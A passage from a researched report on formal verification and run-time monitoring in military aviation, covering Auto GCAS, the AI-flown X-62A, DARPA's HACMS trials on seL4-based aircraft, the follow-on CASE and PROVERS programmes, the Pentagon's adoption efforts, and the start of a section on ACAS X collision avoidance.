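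Test pilots trusted Auto GCAS more once they knew it was 98% reliable. Civil aviation has a far stricter standard for catastrophic failures, which must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A reliability of 98% is tolerable on the F-16 because pilots nearly always avoid the ground themselves, so the system only has to catch the rare exceptions. A monitor for an untrusted neural network would have to prevent many more accidents, so the F-16's good record doesn't show that testing alone would be enough for such a monitor. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a monitor is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

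### Neural networks in the cockpit

DARPA, the US defence research agency, has funded monitors for a taxiing aircraft and geofencing for a helicopter. It has also put AI in control of fighters, starting with the X-62A, a one-of-a-kind F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. In May 2024 an AI system flew it at more than 550 miles per hour with Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall on board, according to *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024). By August 2026 the X-62A was using infrared sensor data to intercept a T-38 jet, according to *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026).

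The X-62A has its own monitor. The aircraft's simulation system confines experiments to part of the range of speeds and manoeuvres that an F-16 can safely handle. If an experiment crosses certain limits, automatic safety trips disconnect the experimental controller and restore the normal F-16 controls. A safety pilot can also take over at any time. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes a further layer planned for a hypothetical test in which a neural network would fly the aircraft into formation with another. This layer, a filter, would correct any command that might cause a collision or take the aircraft outside a geofence.

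Some real tests have used automatic protection more cautiously. In an earlier formation test on the same aircraft, which used a conventional controller, a mid-air collision-avoidance system only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot was the main protection. There seems to be no public record of a formal proof for either the neural networks that later flew the X-62A or its safety trips.

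In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 converted from a standard aircraft. The conversion kit connects to the flight controls without changing the jet's core software, and a pilot on board can switch between human and AI control. According to *美軍 AI 代理自主駕駛 F-16 成功 現役戰機智慧化邁新里程* (葉, 2026), the flight tests followed ground tests and simulations that began in 2024. DARPA's announcement mentions neither an automatic monitor nor formal verification. In Simplex terms, the pilot serves as the monitor, the switch and the backup.

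That can work for a test, but the research is also meant to help develop uncrewed combat aircraft, which will have no pilot on board to flip the switch. DARPA's programme manager, James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform and how far people can trust it. Engineers could answer only some of them with a monitor, because a minimum distance from the ground is much easier to specify than good judgement in a fight.

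Rowanhill and colleagues examined how a neural network with a filter might pass the US military's airworthiness criteria. In the two sections they studied, they found two criteria that a complex network could not practically meet by direct verification. They proposed instead a structured argument that the filter keeps the aircraft safe even when the network's commands are unsafe. This argument would only partly satisfy one of the two criteria, because it covers only the hazards that the filter can prevent. The evidence they call for includes a mathematical derivation of the filter's rules, but most of the work is in showing that the derivation applies to the real aircraft, using reviewed models of the aircraft, limits on outside disturbances, known delays in the controls, simulations and expert review.

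## HACMS: formally verified software on a military helicopter

A run-time monitor is itself a program, so an attacker who can alter it can disable it. Between 2012 and 2017, DARPA tried to use formal proofs to prevent such attacks on vehicles. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) put formally verified software on a small quadcopter and then on a Boeing helicopter, and paid professional hackers to break into both. Even with the full source code, the hackers couldn't take control of the verified versions in flight. But the proofs covered only part of each aircraft, and the hackers' final report lists remaining weaknesses.

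### Attackers who know everything about the vehicle

Researchers had already shown that outsiders could hijack ordinary cars. Fisher and colleagues, who managed HACMS for DARPA, describe how in 2011 a team led by Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage took over a car in four ways without touching it. One used a doctored music file. In 2015 two other hackers disabled a Jeep's transmission while a reporter was driving it on a highway, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

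Many such attacks exploit programming errors such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data and overwrites whatever is stored next to it. The premise of HACMS was that software built with formal methods would contain far fewer of these errors and so be much harder to attack. DARPA thought this might work because seL4 and CompCert already existed.

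The programme's threat model assumed that attackers had no physical access to the vehicle but knew everything about it, including the source code. DARPA concentrated on remote attacks because a single one could hit many vehicles at once. DARPA also assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

HACMS ran in three 18-month phases. Each research team had two vehicles, an open one that everyone in the programme could study and a restricted one that only people with ties to its maker could work on. The air team's open vehicle was a hobby quadcopter, and its restricted vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots. The air team consisted of Boeing, Rockwell Collins, the software company Galois, the University of Minnesota and the Australian research institute NICTA. Its project cost US$18 million, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step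 closer following NICTA tests*. Other teams worked on ground vehicles.

A hired red team first attacked the unmodified vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018), the air team's own account, reports that the attackers broke into the helicopter in less than an hour. They could have crashed it or flown it anywhere. Boeing's engineers had been confident that it was immune, according to DARPA's case study *HACMS*.

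### Contracts, a restricted language and a small kernel

Each aircraft carried two computers. The flight computer kept the aircraft in the air, while the mission computer communicated with the ground and ran the camera. An attacker coming in by radio or through the camera would have to get past the mission computer to reach the flight controls, so the team put most of its effort into the mission computer.

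The engineers first wrote a model of the software's architecture, listing every component and every connection between components. They gave components contracts, each consisting of an assumption about what the component receives and a guarantee about what it does. A simplified version for the mission computer might look like this:

- The radio component guarantees nothing about the messages it passes on.
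- The cryptography component guarantees that it forwards only commands with valid authentication, whatever it receives.
- The network driver assumes that commands reach it only from the cryptography component, and guarantees that it sends the flight computer nothing else.

If the architecture has no other route to the flight computer, every command that arrives there has been authenticated. This follows from the contracts and the connections alone, so engineers don't have to examine the inside of all three components at once, which helps with state explosion. Three components with 1,000 states each have a billion combinations, but checking them one at a time involves only 3,000 states, plus a small check that the contracts fit together.

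A tool called AGREE used a model checker to fit the contracts together automatically, and printed a counterexample when a claim failed. It assumed that the lowest-level components met their contracts, so engineers had to establish this separately, by model checking or testing. On the helicopter, the team applied AGREE to the protocol ground stations use to request control, to confirm that the aircraft would ignore any command a station lacked the authority to give.

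Galois supplied a programming language called Ivory, which generates C code but, unlike C, doesn't let a programmer compute an arbitrary memory address and write to it. Its arrays have fixed lengths, its pointers always point to something, and its type checker rejects programs that break these rules. This prevents buffer overflows and similar errors with little extra work for the programmer, though it doesn't guarantee that a program does what it should. The team rewrote all of the quadcopter's flight-control functions and critical parts of the helicopter's software in Ivory.

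An argument based on contracts fails if a component can bypass the connections in the model, for example by writing directly into the cryptography component's memory. HACMS used the seL4 microkernel to prevent this. A microkernel contains only the parts of an operating system that must run with full control of the hardware. Under seL4, a program can use a piece of memory or a communication channel only if it holds a capability, a token kept by the kernel that identifies the memory or channel and lists what the program may do with it.

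The central proof about seL4 shows that its C code behaves as its specification describes. Further security proofs show that, under this specification, no component can gain more authority than the system's access policy gives it, change data that the policy doesn't let it change, or read another component's data without permission.

A system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and a mistake in setting them up could leave a security gap. The team therefore used a tool called Trusted Build to generate the configuration, and the code connecting the components, from the architecture model.

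### Three proofs about the quadcopter

For the first phase, the air team proved three properties of its modified quadcopter, which it named the SMACCMCopter:

- It is memory safe.
- It discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid authentication.
- It eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it.

The last property has the same form as the formula that NASA's group checked for Remote Agent:

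□(valid message received → ◇ motor controller acts on it)

Without it, a quadcopter that ignored everybody would pass, like the toy train program that refuses every request. But "eventually" sets no deadline, so the formula alone allows a reply an hour late. It also doesn't cover messages blocked by jamming.

The team assumed that an authorised operator may order anything, including a crash, because engineers shouldn't decide in advance what a military user can do with the aircraft. An attacker who steals an operator's identity therefore gets the operator's powers.

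### The red team's trials

The air team delivered the SMACCMCopter after 16 months, with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. It could do most of what the original did, including about 80% of its navigation by GPS waypoints. The red team had six weeks and all the source code and design documents, and did not find a way to break in.

The second phase made the defenders' task harder by adding an ordinary, unverified camera program running on Linux in a separate partition of the mission computer. The team did this because real vehicles nearly always contain some software that is too expensive to replace. Boeing arranged the helicopter's software in a similar way. The red team again failed to break in from outside. DARPA also gave it administrator access to the Linux partition, to simulate an earlier successful attack. The attackers could destroy the camera program, and did so on the quadcopter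 in mid-flight, but they couldn't get out of the partition or disturb the flight.

Boeing's engineers did most of the work on the helicopter themselves, in stages described in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers. The engineers first moved the old mission software, unchanged, onto seL4 inside a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer where an operating system such as Linux runs as though it had the hardware to itself. This added no security, but it let them split the software among isolated partitions and then rewrite the critical ones to run directly on seL4. The helicopter flew with seL4 in July 2015, according to *SMACCM*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed the kernel. Flight tests began 18 months ahead of plan, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

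For the third phase, Boeing added a geofence, which overrides other commands to keep the aircraft inside a set area, and software that determines whether the helicopter is on the ground. Both came with proofs of functional correctness. In February 2017 the helicopter took off from Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board, while malicious software attacked it from the camera and an infected USB stick. These attacks went beyond the original threat model because they required physical access to the aircraft. Some subsystems failed, but the helicopter flew its course and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

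Hackers at the 2021 DEF CON conference also tried to break into the quadcopter and failed. In an accompanying demonstration, attackers got into a conventional version through its camera and flew it back to their own base (*DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

These were demanding tests, because real attackers rarely get the source code and an administrator's account. But they can't show how much of the improvement came from proof. The original quadcopter didn't encrypt its radio link, so conventional security work would have stopped some of the early attacks. Nobody built a comparison aircraft with the same partitions and encryption but without the proofs. The red team also reported problems throughout the programme, and the builders fixed them before the final assessment.

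### Weaknesses that remained

DARPA writes that nobody has yet hacked the system. The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credits the builders with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack" but adds that vulnerabilities remained.

Some of the weaknesses were in the specifications. One of the air vehicles could be made to leave its geofence, and one of the ground vehicles could be made to run into obstacles because its designers had modelled its braking badly. This was the same problem as with the monitor on the slippery road. Other weaknesses were in communications security, most of which DARPA had ruled out of scope early on. Non-experts also sometimes misused the tools and believed they had stronger guarantees than they did.

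The two accounts are easier to reconcile if one separates the proved components from the vehicles as a whole. Cofer and colleagues quote the red team's final assessment, which reports no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in any of the formally verified components the team examined. The proved code seems to have met its specifications, and the remaining problems came mostly from omissions or errors in those specifications.

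Draper Laboratory also tried to check some of the Ivory code independently, using its own formal tools. It proved that a program for blinking two lights was correct. It also used its model checker to find a replay attack, in which an attacker records a valid message and sends it again later, but people had already found that attack by hand. Both results are useful as trials of the tools, though a program that blinks lights is much simpler than a helicopter's software.

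### What seL4 cost

According to Fisher and colleagues, writing seL4 took two person-years and proving it correct took 11. The developers spent another nine on proof tools and methods, bringing the total to 22. The often quoted figure of 20 person-years counts only the proof and the tools. Fisher and colleagues' table gives 13 because it leaves out the tools. For someone starting a similar project with the tools already in place, the 11 person-years for the proof are probably the most relevant figure.

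Reported sizes for the proof also vary by source and date. Fisher and colleagues give about 480,000 lines of proof for about 10,000 lines of C. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, gives 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C in the first version, and says the proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. The 480,000 figure presumably includes some proofs added after the first version.

At the original pace, one person verified about 770 lines of C a year. The Little Bird's original mission software had 87,000 lines, so its proof would have taken about 113 person-years at that pace. That estimate is optimistic because Heiser, whose group developed seL4, reports that effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If the specification grew in proportion to the code, the proof would have taken about 1,150 person-years.

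Splitting a program into independent parts reduces the effort of verifying it. With ten equal parts, each takes a hundredth of the effort needed for the whole, so together they take a tenth. In practice the total is higher, because the parts also need specifications for how they interact. A microkernel can't be split up much because its functions depend heavily on one another, which is one reason seL4 took so much effort to verify for its size. Another is that nobody can state briefly what a correct microkernel does.

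The developers also had to keep the kernel fast, and every shortcut for speed needed its own proof. In one standard test, the verified kernel took 227 processor cycles to pass a message, compared with 206 for a related unverified kernel. Heiser argues that building and verifying the kernel took no more effort than building other high-assurance software, which comes without proof, but that only a component many systems can reuse would justify that effort. HACMS reused the kernel, which others had already paid to verify, to contain software that would remain unverified.

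### New processors and features, 2020 to 2026

A proof about seL4 covers a particular configuration on a particular type of processor, so each new processor or major feature requires more proof work. The developers completed the original proof, for 32-bit Arm processors, in 2009. They completed one for 64-bit RISC-V, an open processor design, in June 2020. Heiser (2021) announced in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* that by May 2021 they had extended the RISC-V proof to the compiled program that the processor runs. With such a proof, users no longer have to trust the compiler.

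Proofcraft (2026), a company that now does much of this work, reports two large additions. In June 2026 it finished the functional-correctness proof, on RISC-V, of a version for mixed-criticality systems. This version limits how much processor time each task may take, so a busy network driver, for example, can't delay a control loop past its deadline. Three months earlier, Heiser had expected that proof in 2027. The company is now moving the proof to 64-bit Arm with DARPA money. In August, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, it completed the security proofs for 64-bit Arm by showing that programs can't learn each other's data without permission.

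The table combines seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with these later results. Years appear where the proof is recent.

| Version of seL4 | Code meets specification | No unauthorised changes | No unauthorised reading | Compiled program proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm, with virtual machines | yes | no | no | no |
| 64-bit Arm, with virtual machines | yes (2024) | yes (2025) | yes (2026) | no |
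| 64-bit RISC-V | yes (2020) | yes | yes | yes (2021) |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | yes (2026) | no | no | no |
| 64-bit Intel | yes | no | no | no |

Porting verified seL4 to new hardware now takes less work. Gerwin Klein of Proofcraft reported in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025) that the share of Arm hardware platforms with a verified seL4 had risen from 13% to 90% in a year, and that one new platform had needed no work from proof engineers.

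Proofcraft also made the security proofs easier to use. They used to require a single fixed timetable, built into the kernel, for as long as the system ran. Since June 2026, a system can switch between several prepared timetables, for instance to use longer time slices while virtual machines start up.

The row for 64-bit Arm is relevant to the HACMS trials because the aircraft ran Linux in virtual machines. Barry (2026), a Proofcraft engineer, explains that virtual processors were new to seL4's security proofs and needed new proof techniques, because their contents can stay in the hardware's registers when the kernel switches between programs. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, in 2018 the seL4 version with hardware support for virtual machines had a current functional-correctness proof on 32-bit Arm, but the full set of proofs covered only the version without that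 support. The Little Bird's mission computer originally had an Intel-type (x86) processor, for which no proof was current, and Cofer and colleagues mention no change of processor.

The theorem doesn't seem to have covered the exact software that flew on the helicopter, so DARPA goes too far when it writes that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition. The isolation did hold in every trial, and the kernel's design and its proofs for other configurations gave good reason to expect that.

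### Outside the proofs

Even a fully verified configuration of seL4 depends on parts that its developers have checked only by review and testing. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, about 1,200 lines of boot code, the management of the processor's caches, and the hardware itself. Secrets can also leak when one program infers them from how long another takes. Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor, and a bad driver could use one to overwrite the kernel. Additional hardware can block this, but the models for the verified configurations don't yet include it. The proofs cover only a single processor core, though work on several cores is under way.

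Despite these gaps, the verified code has an excellent record. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional-correctness defects in it since 2009, while developers have found small defects in every class of unverified code in the same kernel. The Foundation exists to promote seL4, so it isn't neutral. Still, the comparison is more informative than most, because similar programmers wrote both kinds of code for the same product.

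Far more was unproved on the helicopter. Its flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without such a proof. The team accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. Most of the Trusted Build tool was also unverified, and the final step from the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole aircraft was an informal argument. seL4's developers also warn that their approach suits only properties that the separation between components can enforce, and becomes less useful when a property depends on the behaviour of many large trusted components.

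Whether an autonomous aircraft makes good decisions is one of those difficult properties. The Little Bird had flown itself for years before HACMS, and the programme set out to protect that ability from intruders, not to prove that the aircraft made good decisions. The mission-management software, rewritten in Ivory, shouldn't crash because of a memory error, but there was no proof that it would choose a sensible route. The geofence could stop the aircraft from leaving an area but didn't control what it did inside.

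## Moving the HACMS tools into American weapons programmes, 2017 to 2026

During the last phase of HACMS, DARPA's researchers began looking for military programmes that could use their tools. Fisher and colleagues describe several transition studies of existing systems: small ground robots, self-driving kits for military transport vehicles, control displays for shipboard machinery, networked weapons, and satellites. Every study produced a report on which HACMS technologies could help, and some also included a trial of them on part of the system.

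The programme's managers hoped military agencies would demand proofs of correctness when they invited bids, so that companies would have to learn how to produce them. The companies could then use the same skills on civilian products such as insulin pumps and pacemakers. RATP had created demand in much this way when it made Matra use the B method. Nine years after HACMS ended, the Pentagon was still asking industry how to write such a requirement.

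The move began on a small scale in April 2017, when DARPA gave Rockwell Collins a follow-on contract to apply the HACMS techniques, starting with work for the US Navy (Satellite Evolution, *DARPA selects Rockwell Collins to apply cybersecurity technology to new platforms*, 2017). The announcement doesn't name the Navy programmes. By August DARPA was reporting that some HACMS technology had moved to defence and commercial users.

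Congress also ordered the Pentagon to study the HACMS tools and similar methods, in a clause of the defence authorisation act of 2018, according to Fisher in *DARPA’s HACMS Program*. This was a much weaker requirement than an order to buy software built with the tools.

### CASE: ordinary engineers use the tools

HACMS had depended heavily on specialists. DARPA's next programme, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), aimed to make the approach repeatable and scalable (Cofer, *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering*, 2022). Darren Cofer works for Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins.

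Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale*, illustrate their toolset, BriefCASE, with a surveillance drone that relies on an old, unverified program to plan its flights. Suppose the analysis tools warn that a hacked ground station could send this planner malformed messages. The engineer selects a filter from a library of standard remedies, and the tools do most of the rest:

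1. They insert the filter into the model of the drone's software, between the radio and the planner, and give it a contract. The filter assumes nothing about what it receives and guarantees that it passes on only well-formed messages.
2. They generate the filter's program, with a proof that it meets the contract right down to the instructions the processor runs.
3. AGREE, the contract checker from HACMS, confirms that the contracts of all the components fit together.
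4. A code generator produces the software that connects the components and the configuration for seL4. An automatic check confirms that the configuration contains every connection in the model and no others.
5. The tools add the filter to a structured argument that the drone is secure. One of the claims in this argument is that messages can't bypass the filter.

If someone later adds a direct link from the radio to the planner, the claim about bypassing fails, and so does the argument that relies on it. This matters because engineers change designs constantly, and a proof about one version may not apply to the next. The check on connections also narrows a gap in HACMS, where most of the tool that configured seL4 was unverified.

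For the final trial, Collins engineers used BriefCASE on the cockpit electronics of the CH-47F, a military transport helicopter. They wanted to let pilots and soldiers connect tablet computers wirelessly and see nearby air traffic, without letting attackers in. They turned an existing video-processing module into a secure gateway running seL4, with filters for messages and monitors to detect faked aircraft positions. The final demonstration, in Huntsville, Alabama, in December 2021, included spoofed aircraft and malicious code on a tablet.

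Most of the team were product engineers with no experience of formal methods. They finished on time and within budget, but the researchers helped them write the specifications. They found the documentation thin and had to speed up some monitors that ran more slowly than expected. They wrote the gateway's network adapters by hand because the tools couldn't generate them.

Nobody had updated the seL4 proofs for the processor boards in the demonstration. Cofer and colleagues reasonably expected only minor differences from the proofs for similar boards, but the Little Bird had flown with a similar gap. The trial also took place in a laboratory that reproduces the helicopter's electronics, and Cofer and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. The trial is better evidence that engineers can use the tools than that the Army wanted the gateway.

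### PROVERS: drone software inside a virtual machine

DARPA's current programme of this kind is Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS). DARPA's *PROVERS* describes it as a 42-month effort to make formal methods accessible to ordinary software developers and to reduce the work of repairing proofs when code changes. A red team attacks the results, and a separate research centre measures them.

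Collins leads a PROVERS team, INSPECTA. *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications* (Cofer, 2024) includes a slide from a 2022 presentation that compares defence contractors with large technology companies. According to the slide, the contractors strongly need secure software, but they struggle to recruit skilled people, have less money, and find the tools fragile and hard to fit into their existing processes. The technology companies have skilled staff, vast resources and control over their own processes. INSPECTA's members include Proofcraft, whose work on moving seL4's proofs to new processors is meant to remove one of the contractors' obstacles.

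The team chose a family of small, tube-launched US Army drones as the eventual platform for its tools. It is working with RapidEdge, a Collins software product that lets several drones carry out a mission together. An operator sets the goal, and RapidEdge plans each drone's actions and sends airspeed, bank and climb commands to the drone's autopilot.

Cofer (2025), in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System*, reports the first result, from a test in which the team ran RapidEdge, unmodified, in a Linux virtual machine on top of seL4 on a real processor board. The board was connected to a simulation of everything else, including the aircraft and its sensors. The software completed a simulated surveillance mission with several drones and behaved as it had in an earlier flight demonstration.

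RapidEdge needs several processor cores to run at full speed, but seL4's support for this was unfinished. The team therefore put one virtual machine on a development board and left two of RapidEdge's applications, which didn't fit on a single core, in the simulator. It used a development board because the flight hardware was about to change.

The result shows that existing autonomy software can run on seL4 without a rewrite, which could save a contractor a great deal of money. The security gain was limited at this stage because, although the kernel can stop an intruder from leaving the virtual machine, an intruder inside it would already have access to the mission-planning software. Isolation will be worth more once the team adds the components it plans to run outside the virtual machine, which are a firewall, a message guard and a monitor for suspicious behaviour. seL4 also had no proof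 against unauthorised reading on 64-bit Arm processors, the type on this board, until 2026.

AI may help with the shortage of experts. Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, had a language model turn written requirements for an infant incubator into contracts. With ordinary prompting, the model worked for more than 33 minutes without completing one block of contracts. The researchers then gave it reusable rules for translating requirements and feedback from verification tools, and it completed the whole task, with more than 40 contracts. The two recorded demonstrations used different versions of the model, so the rules may not account for all of the improvement. The incubator is a standard teaching example, and the team had not yet tried the method on its drone platform.

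### Idle tools and new pilot projects

In *DARPA touts 'formal methods' for nipping cyber disasters in the bud*, Albon (2025) reported that by February 2025 DARPA officials were urging defence managers to use cybersecurity tools that were lying idle. Reporting on a DARPA demonstration day, Albon wrote that some tools had entered programmes of record "but adoption has been limited". Kathleen Fisher, who by then directed DARPA's Information Innovation Office, blamed "learned helplessness". Fisher said officials had come to assume that software would always have vulnerabilities, and paid billions to fix them after attacks. DARPA was more upbeat in its own summary, saying that many tools had moved to the services, but it also said that broad adoption was still needed.

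DARPA was still looking for users for its tools in March 2025, when it asked for information about defence systems that the tools could make more resilient (SAM Daily, 2025).

One difficulty is that most military software already exists. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) claims that its tools can prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities in nearly all existing and future defence systems. But the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) warns that formal methods work best on software designed with proof in mind and are hard to apply to older code. Fisher and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in 2017 and advised engineers not to verify existing code. Even DARPA's document credits recent progress partly to writing code and proofs together. Newer tools can extract models from old code and check them for particular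 faults. This is useful, but it falls well short of proving that a whole aircraft has no exploitable vulnerabilities.

DARPA is now testing such tools on military systems already in use, through a set of pilot projects called the Resilient Software Systems Capstone. DARPA and the armed services share the cost, and each project runs for about 24 months. The projects are meant to measure the gain in resilience and the cost, time and expertise required, and to produce a published guide for others, according to DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone*. A companion scheme, the Accelerator, offers contractors seed money for smaller, 18-month projects. A red team attacks each Accelerator system before and after the tools are in place, which should measure the improvement better than a demonstration would.

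The Air Force was the first to name a Capstone system, the MQ-9 Reaper drone. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) explains that testing after a software upgrade to an older weapon typically takes 12 to 18 months, and that the tools could move some of this testing earlier. The Navy, the Army and NASA were discussing their own projects.

The Air Force team chose the Reaper because it presented lower technical and cultural barriers than other systems. This is a sensible place to start, but it means the results may look better than a typical programme could expect. Work on the Reaper began in 2025, and the Pentagon's schedule for the Capstone projects runs to 2028.

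DARPA also tried persuasion. Daigle (2025), in *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques*, reports that more than 300 people attended the agency's colloquium in June 2025, where Fisher said it was offering "tried-and-true technology". AdaCore's *Formal Methods in Practice* reports that one piece of advice from the meeting was to avoid the phrase "formal methods" and speak to programme managers about "software acceleration tools". DARPA's announcement about the Reaper uses the same phrase.

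### The Pentagon's draft strategy

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further than the 2018 act in its report on the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2026, directing the Secretary of Defense to write a comprehensive strategy for moving DARPA's formal methods research into production across the department. Forrest Shull, the Pentagon's principal director for advanced computing and software, presented a draft in May 2026. In *Provable Security*, Shull (2026) marks the draft "pre-decisional", so officials had not yet approved it.

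Shull lists four obstacles. Too few people in government or industry have the expertise. Verification needs special tools and close coordination between verification experts and developers. People wrongly believe it is always prohibitively slow and expensive. No clear policy recognises or rewards its use.

Shull's plan suggests that the belief about cost has some basis. Its first pillar is to collect evidence on costs and benefits, because the Pentagon can't yet tell programmes what to expect. Shull cites a 2025 assessment of one acquisition that found improvements in cost, quality and schedule, but doesn't name the product or give any figures. Proving seL4 correct was expensive, taking eleven person-years, but using a memory-safe language costs far less, so a programme manager needs to know which method is being proposed.

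The plan's other two pillars are fitting the tools into normal development and working with industry. Speed matters in normal development because more than 80 programmes now follow an acquisition policy that requires them to deliver working software at least once a year, so a proof that takes two years to repair would be no use to them.

Shull proposes five "ratcheting levels", so a programme can start with cheaper methods and add stronger ones where it needs them. Each level defines something a contractor could deliver.

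| Level | What the contractor delivers | A similar example from HACMS or CASE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A description of the system's architecture, extracted automatically | Architecture models, though engineers wrote these themselves |
| 2 | Automated descriptions of every valid input at every interface | Contracts for message filters |
| 3 | A certificate of memory safety for each module and the whole system | Quadcopter software in Ivory |
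| 4 | Models and proofs of stated properties | The proof that the quadcopter discards unauthenticated messages |
| 5 | Specifications of full functional correctness, with proofs of security against defined threats | seL4 |

This is a practical way to write formal methods into contracts, and many programmes could probably meet the lower levels. But those levels guarantee much less than "provable security" suggests. Shull sums up level 3 as "No data corruption, no data leakage", yet a memory-safe program can still send a secret to the wrong person. A contractor could also satisfy the first three levels without proving anything about where a drone flies or what it attacks.

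Shull ended by asking the audience how the government would describe requirements for a "cyber resiliency block upgrade", monitor progress and know whether the work had succeeded. The virtuous cycle that Fisher and colleagues had hoped for depended on answers to these questions. In July, in an abstract for CAV's 2026 workshop *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)*, Cofer still saw barriers to adoption in defence and aerospace, while large technology companies were using formal methods at scale.

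### Looking for the 20 transitions

Shull also claims in the presentation that there have been "over 20 successful transitions" of DARPA technology to defence acquisition programmes, but names none. Public documents identify several projects that might be among them. The table places each project on the five-step scale, from a laboratory result (step 1) to routine use (step 5).

| Project | What happened | Step | Autonomous? |
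|---|---|---|---|
| HACMS transition studies | Reports, and some trials on parts of systems | Mostly 1 | Ground robots and truck kits |
| Navy programmes, 2017 | DARPA awarded a contract but did not name the systems | Unknown | Unknown |
| Satellites and self-driving convoy trucks | DARPA reports success but gives few details | 1 or 2 | Trucks |
| CH-47F gateway, 2021 | Product engineers built and showed it in a laboratory | 1 for the gateway, 3 for the tools | No |
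| RapidEdge on seL4, 2025 | It ran a simulated mission | 1 | Yes |
| MQ-9 Reaper, from 2025 | A pilot project is under way | 3 | Mainly remotely piloted |

None of these projects has publicly reached step 4, a certified product or programme of record, let alone routine use. The autonomous projects are the ground robots, the trucks and RapidEdge. The truck kits in the HACMS studies may be the same project as the convoy trucks. The public evidence for RapidEdge goes no further than simulation.

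This doesn't refute Shull's figure. The military has good reasons not to reveal which weapons use which security software, and Albon also reports that some of the tools are in programmes of record. But DARPA's tools cover much more than vehicles. Its list of programmes includes Safe Documents, which makes file-reading software safer, and TRACTOR, which translates old C code into the memory-safe language Rust. A "transition" could therefore involve an office network, and it can mean either that a programme relies on the tool or that it is only trying it out.

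Even if all 20 transitions led to routine use, adoption could still be limited. The software acquisition policy alone covers more than 80 programmes, and the Pentagon has many others. Twenty transitions over about a decade would be a respectable result for a research agency, but they wouldn't make formal methods a normal part of building weapons.

### ALIAS: autonomy delivered without a published proof

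DARPA has also moved an autonomous aircraft to the Army through a different programme, the Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System (ALIAS). ALIAS paid for MATRIX, autonomy software and equipment that the helicopter maker Sikorsky developed for existing aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in March that the Army had received an experimental Black Hawk helicopter equipped with MATRIX, for advanced operational testing.

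A Black Hawk fitted with MATRIX flew with nobody on board in 2022, which DARPA calls a world first for the type. DARPA says the system showed it could handle an entire mission, from checks before take-off to landing, and respond to simulated failures. The agency cites these demonstrations, which ranged from basic manoeuvres to complex missions, as evidence that MATRIX works. Its announcement mentions no formal proof, and there seems to be no public record of one. Sikorsky may have used formal tools on some parts without publicising it, but DARPA did not offer that work to the Army as grounds for confidence.

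DARPA calls the delivery a transition and the programme's "capstone achievement". On the five-step scale it is a pilot project, because the Army will use the helicopter for experiments, adding sensors and exploring flights with smaller crews or none. MATRIX has still made more publicly known progress than RapidEdge on seL4, because the Army has a whole aircraft that can fly a mission by itself, while the drone software has not yet flown on the verified kernel.

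## Aircraft collision avoidance: which verified systems were fielded

Specifying that two aircraft must not collide is much easier than specifying good mission planning. Over the past decade or so, researchers have tried three ways of proving that collision avoidance systems meet this requirement. One group worked out when the advice of a new American system, ACAS X, is provably safe. Others verified neural networks that might have replaced the lookup tables in ACAS Xu, the version for drones. A group at NASA wrote its own algorithms for drones and proved them correct. ACAS X and NASA's algorithms both entered official standards, but there is no good evidence that the neural networks got past the prototype stage.

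### Safe regions for ACAS X

After a series of mid-air collisions in the 1970s, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began developing TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. All large passenger aircraft must now carry it. It has prevented many collisions, though in 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions. The FAA designed ACAS X to replace it.

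TCAS follows geometric rules, whereas ACAS X looks up its advice in a table that a computer optimised in advance. For each situation, the table scores instructions such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", along with "clear of conflict", which requires no action. The optimisation heavily penalises near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It also slightly penalises every alert, because pilots won't accept a system that keeps interrupting them.

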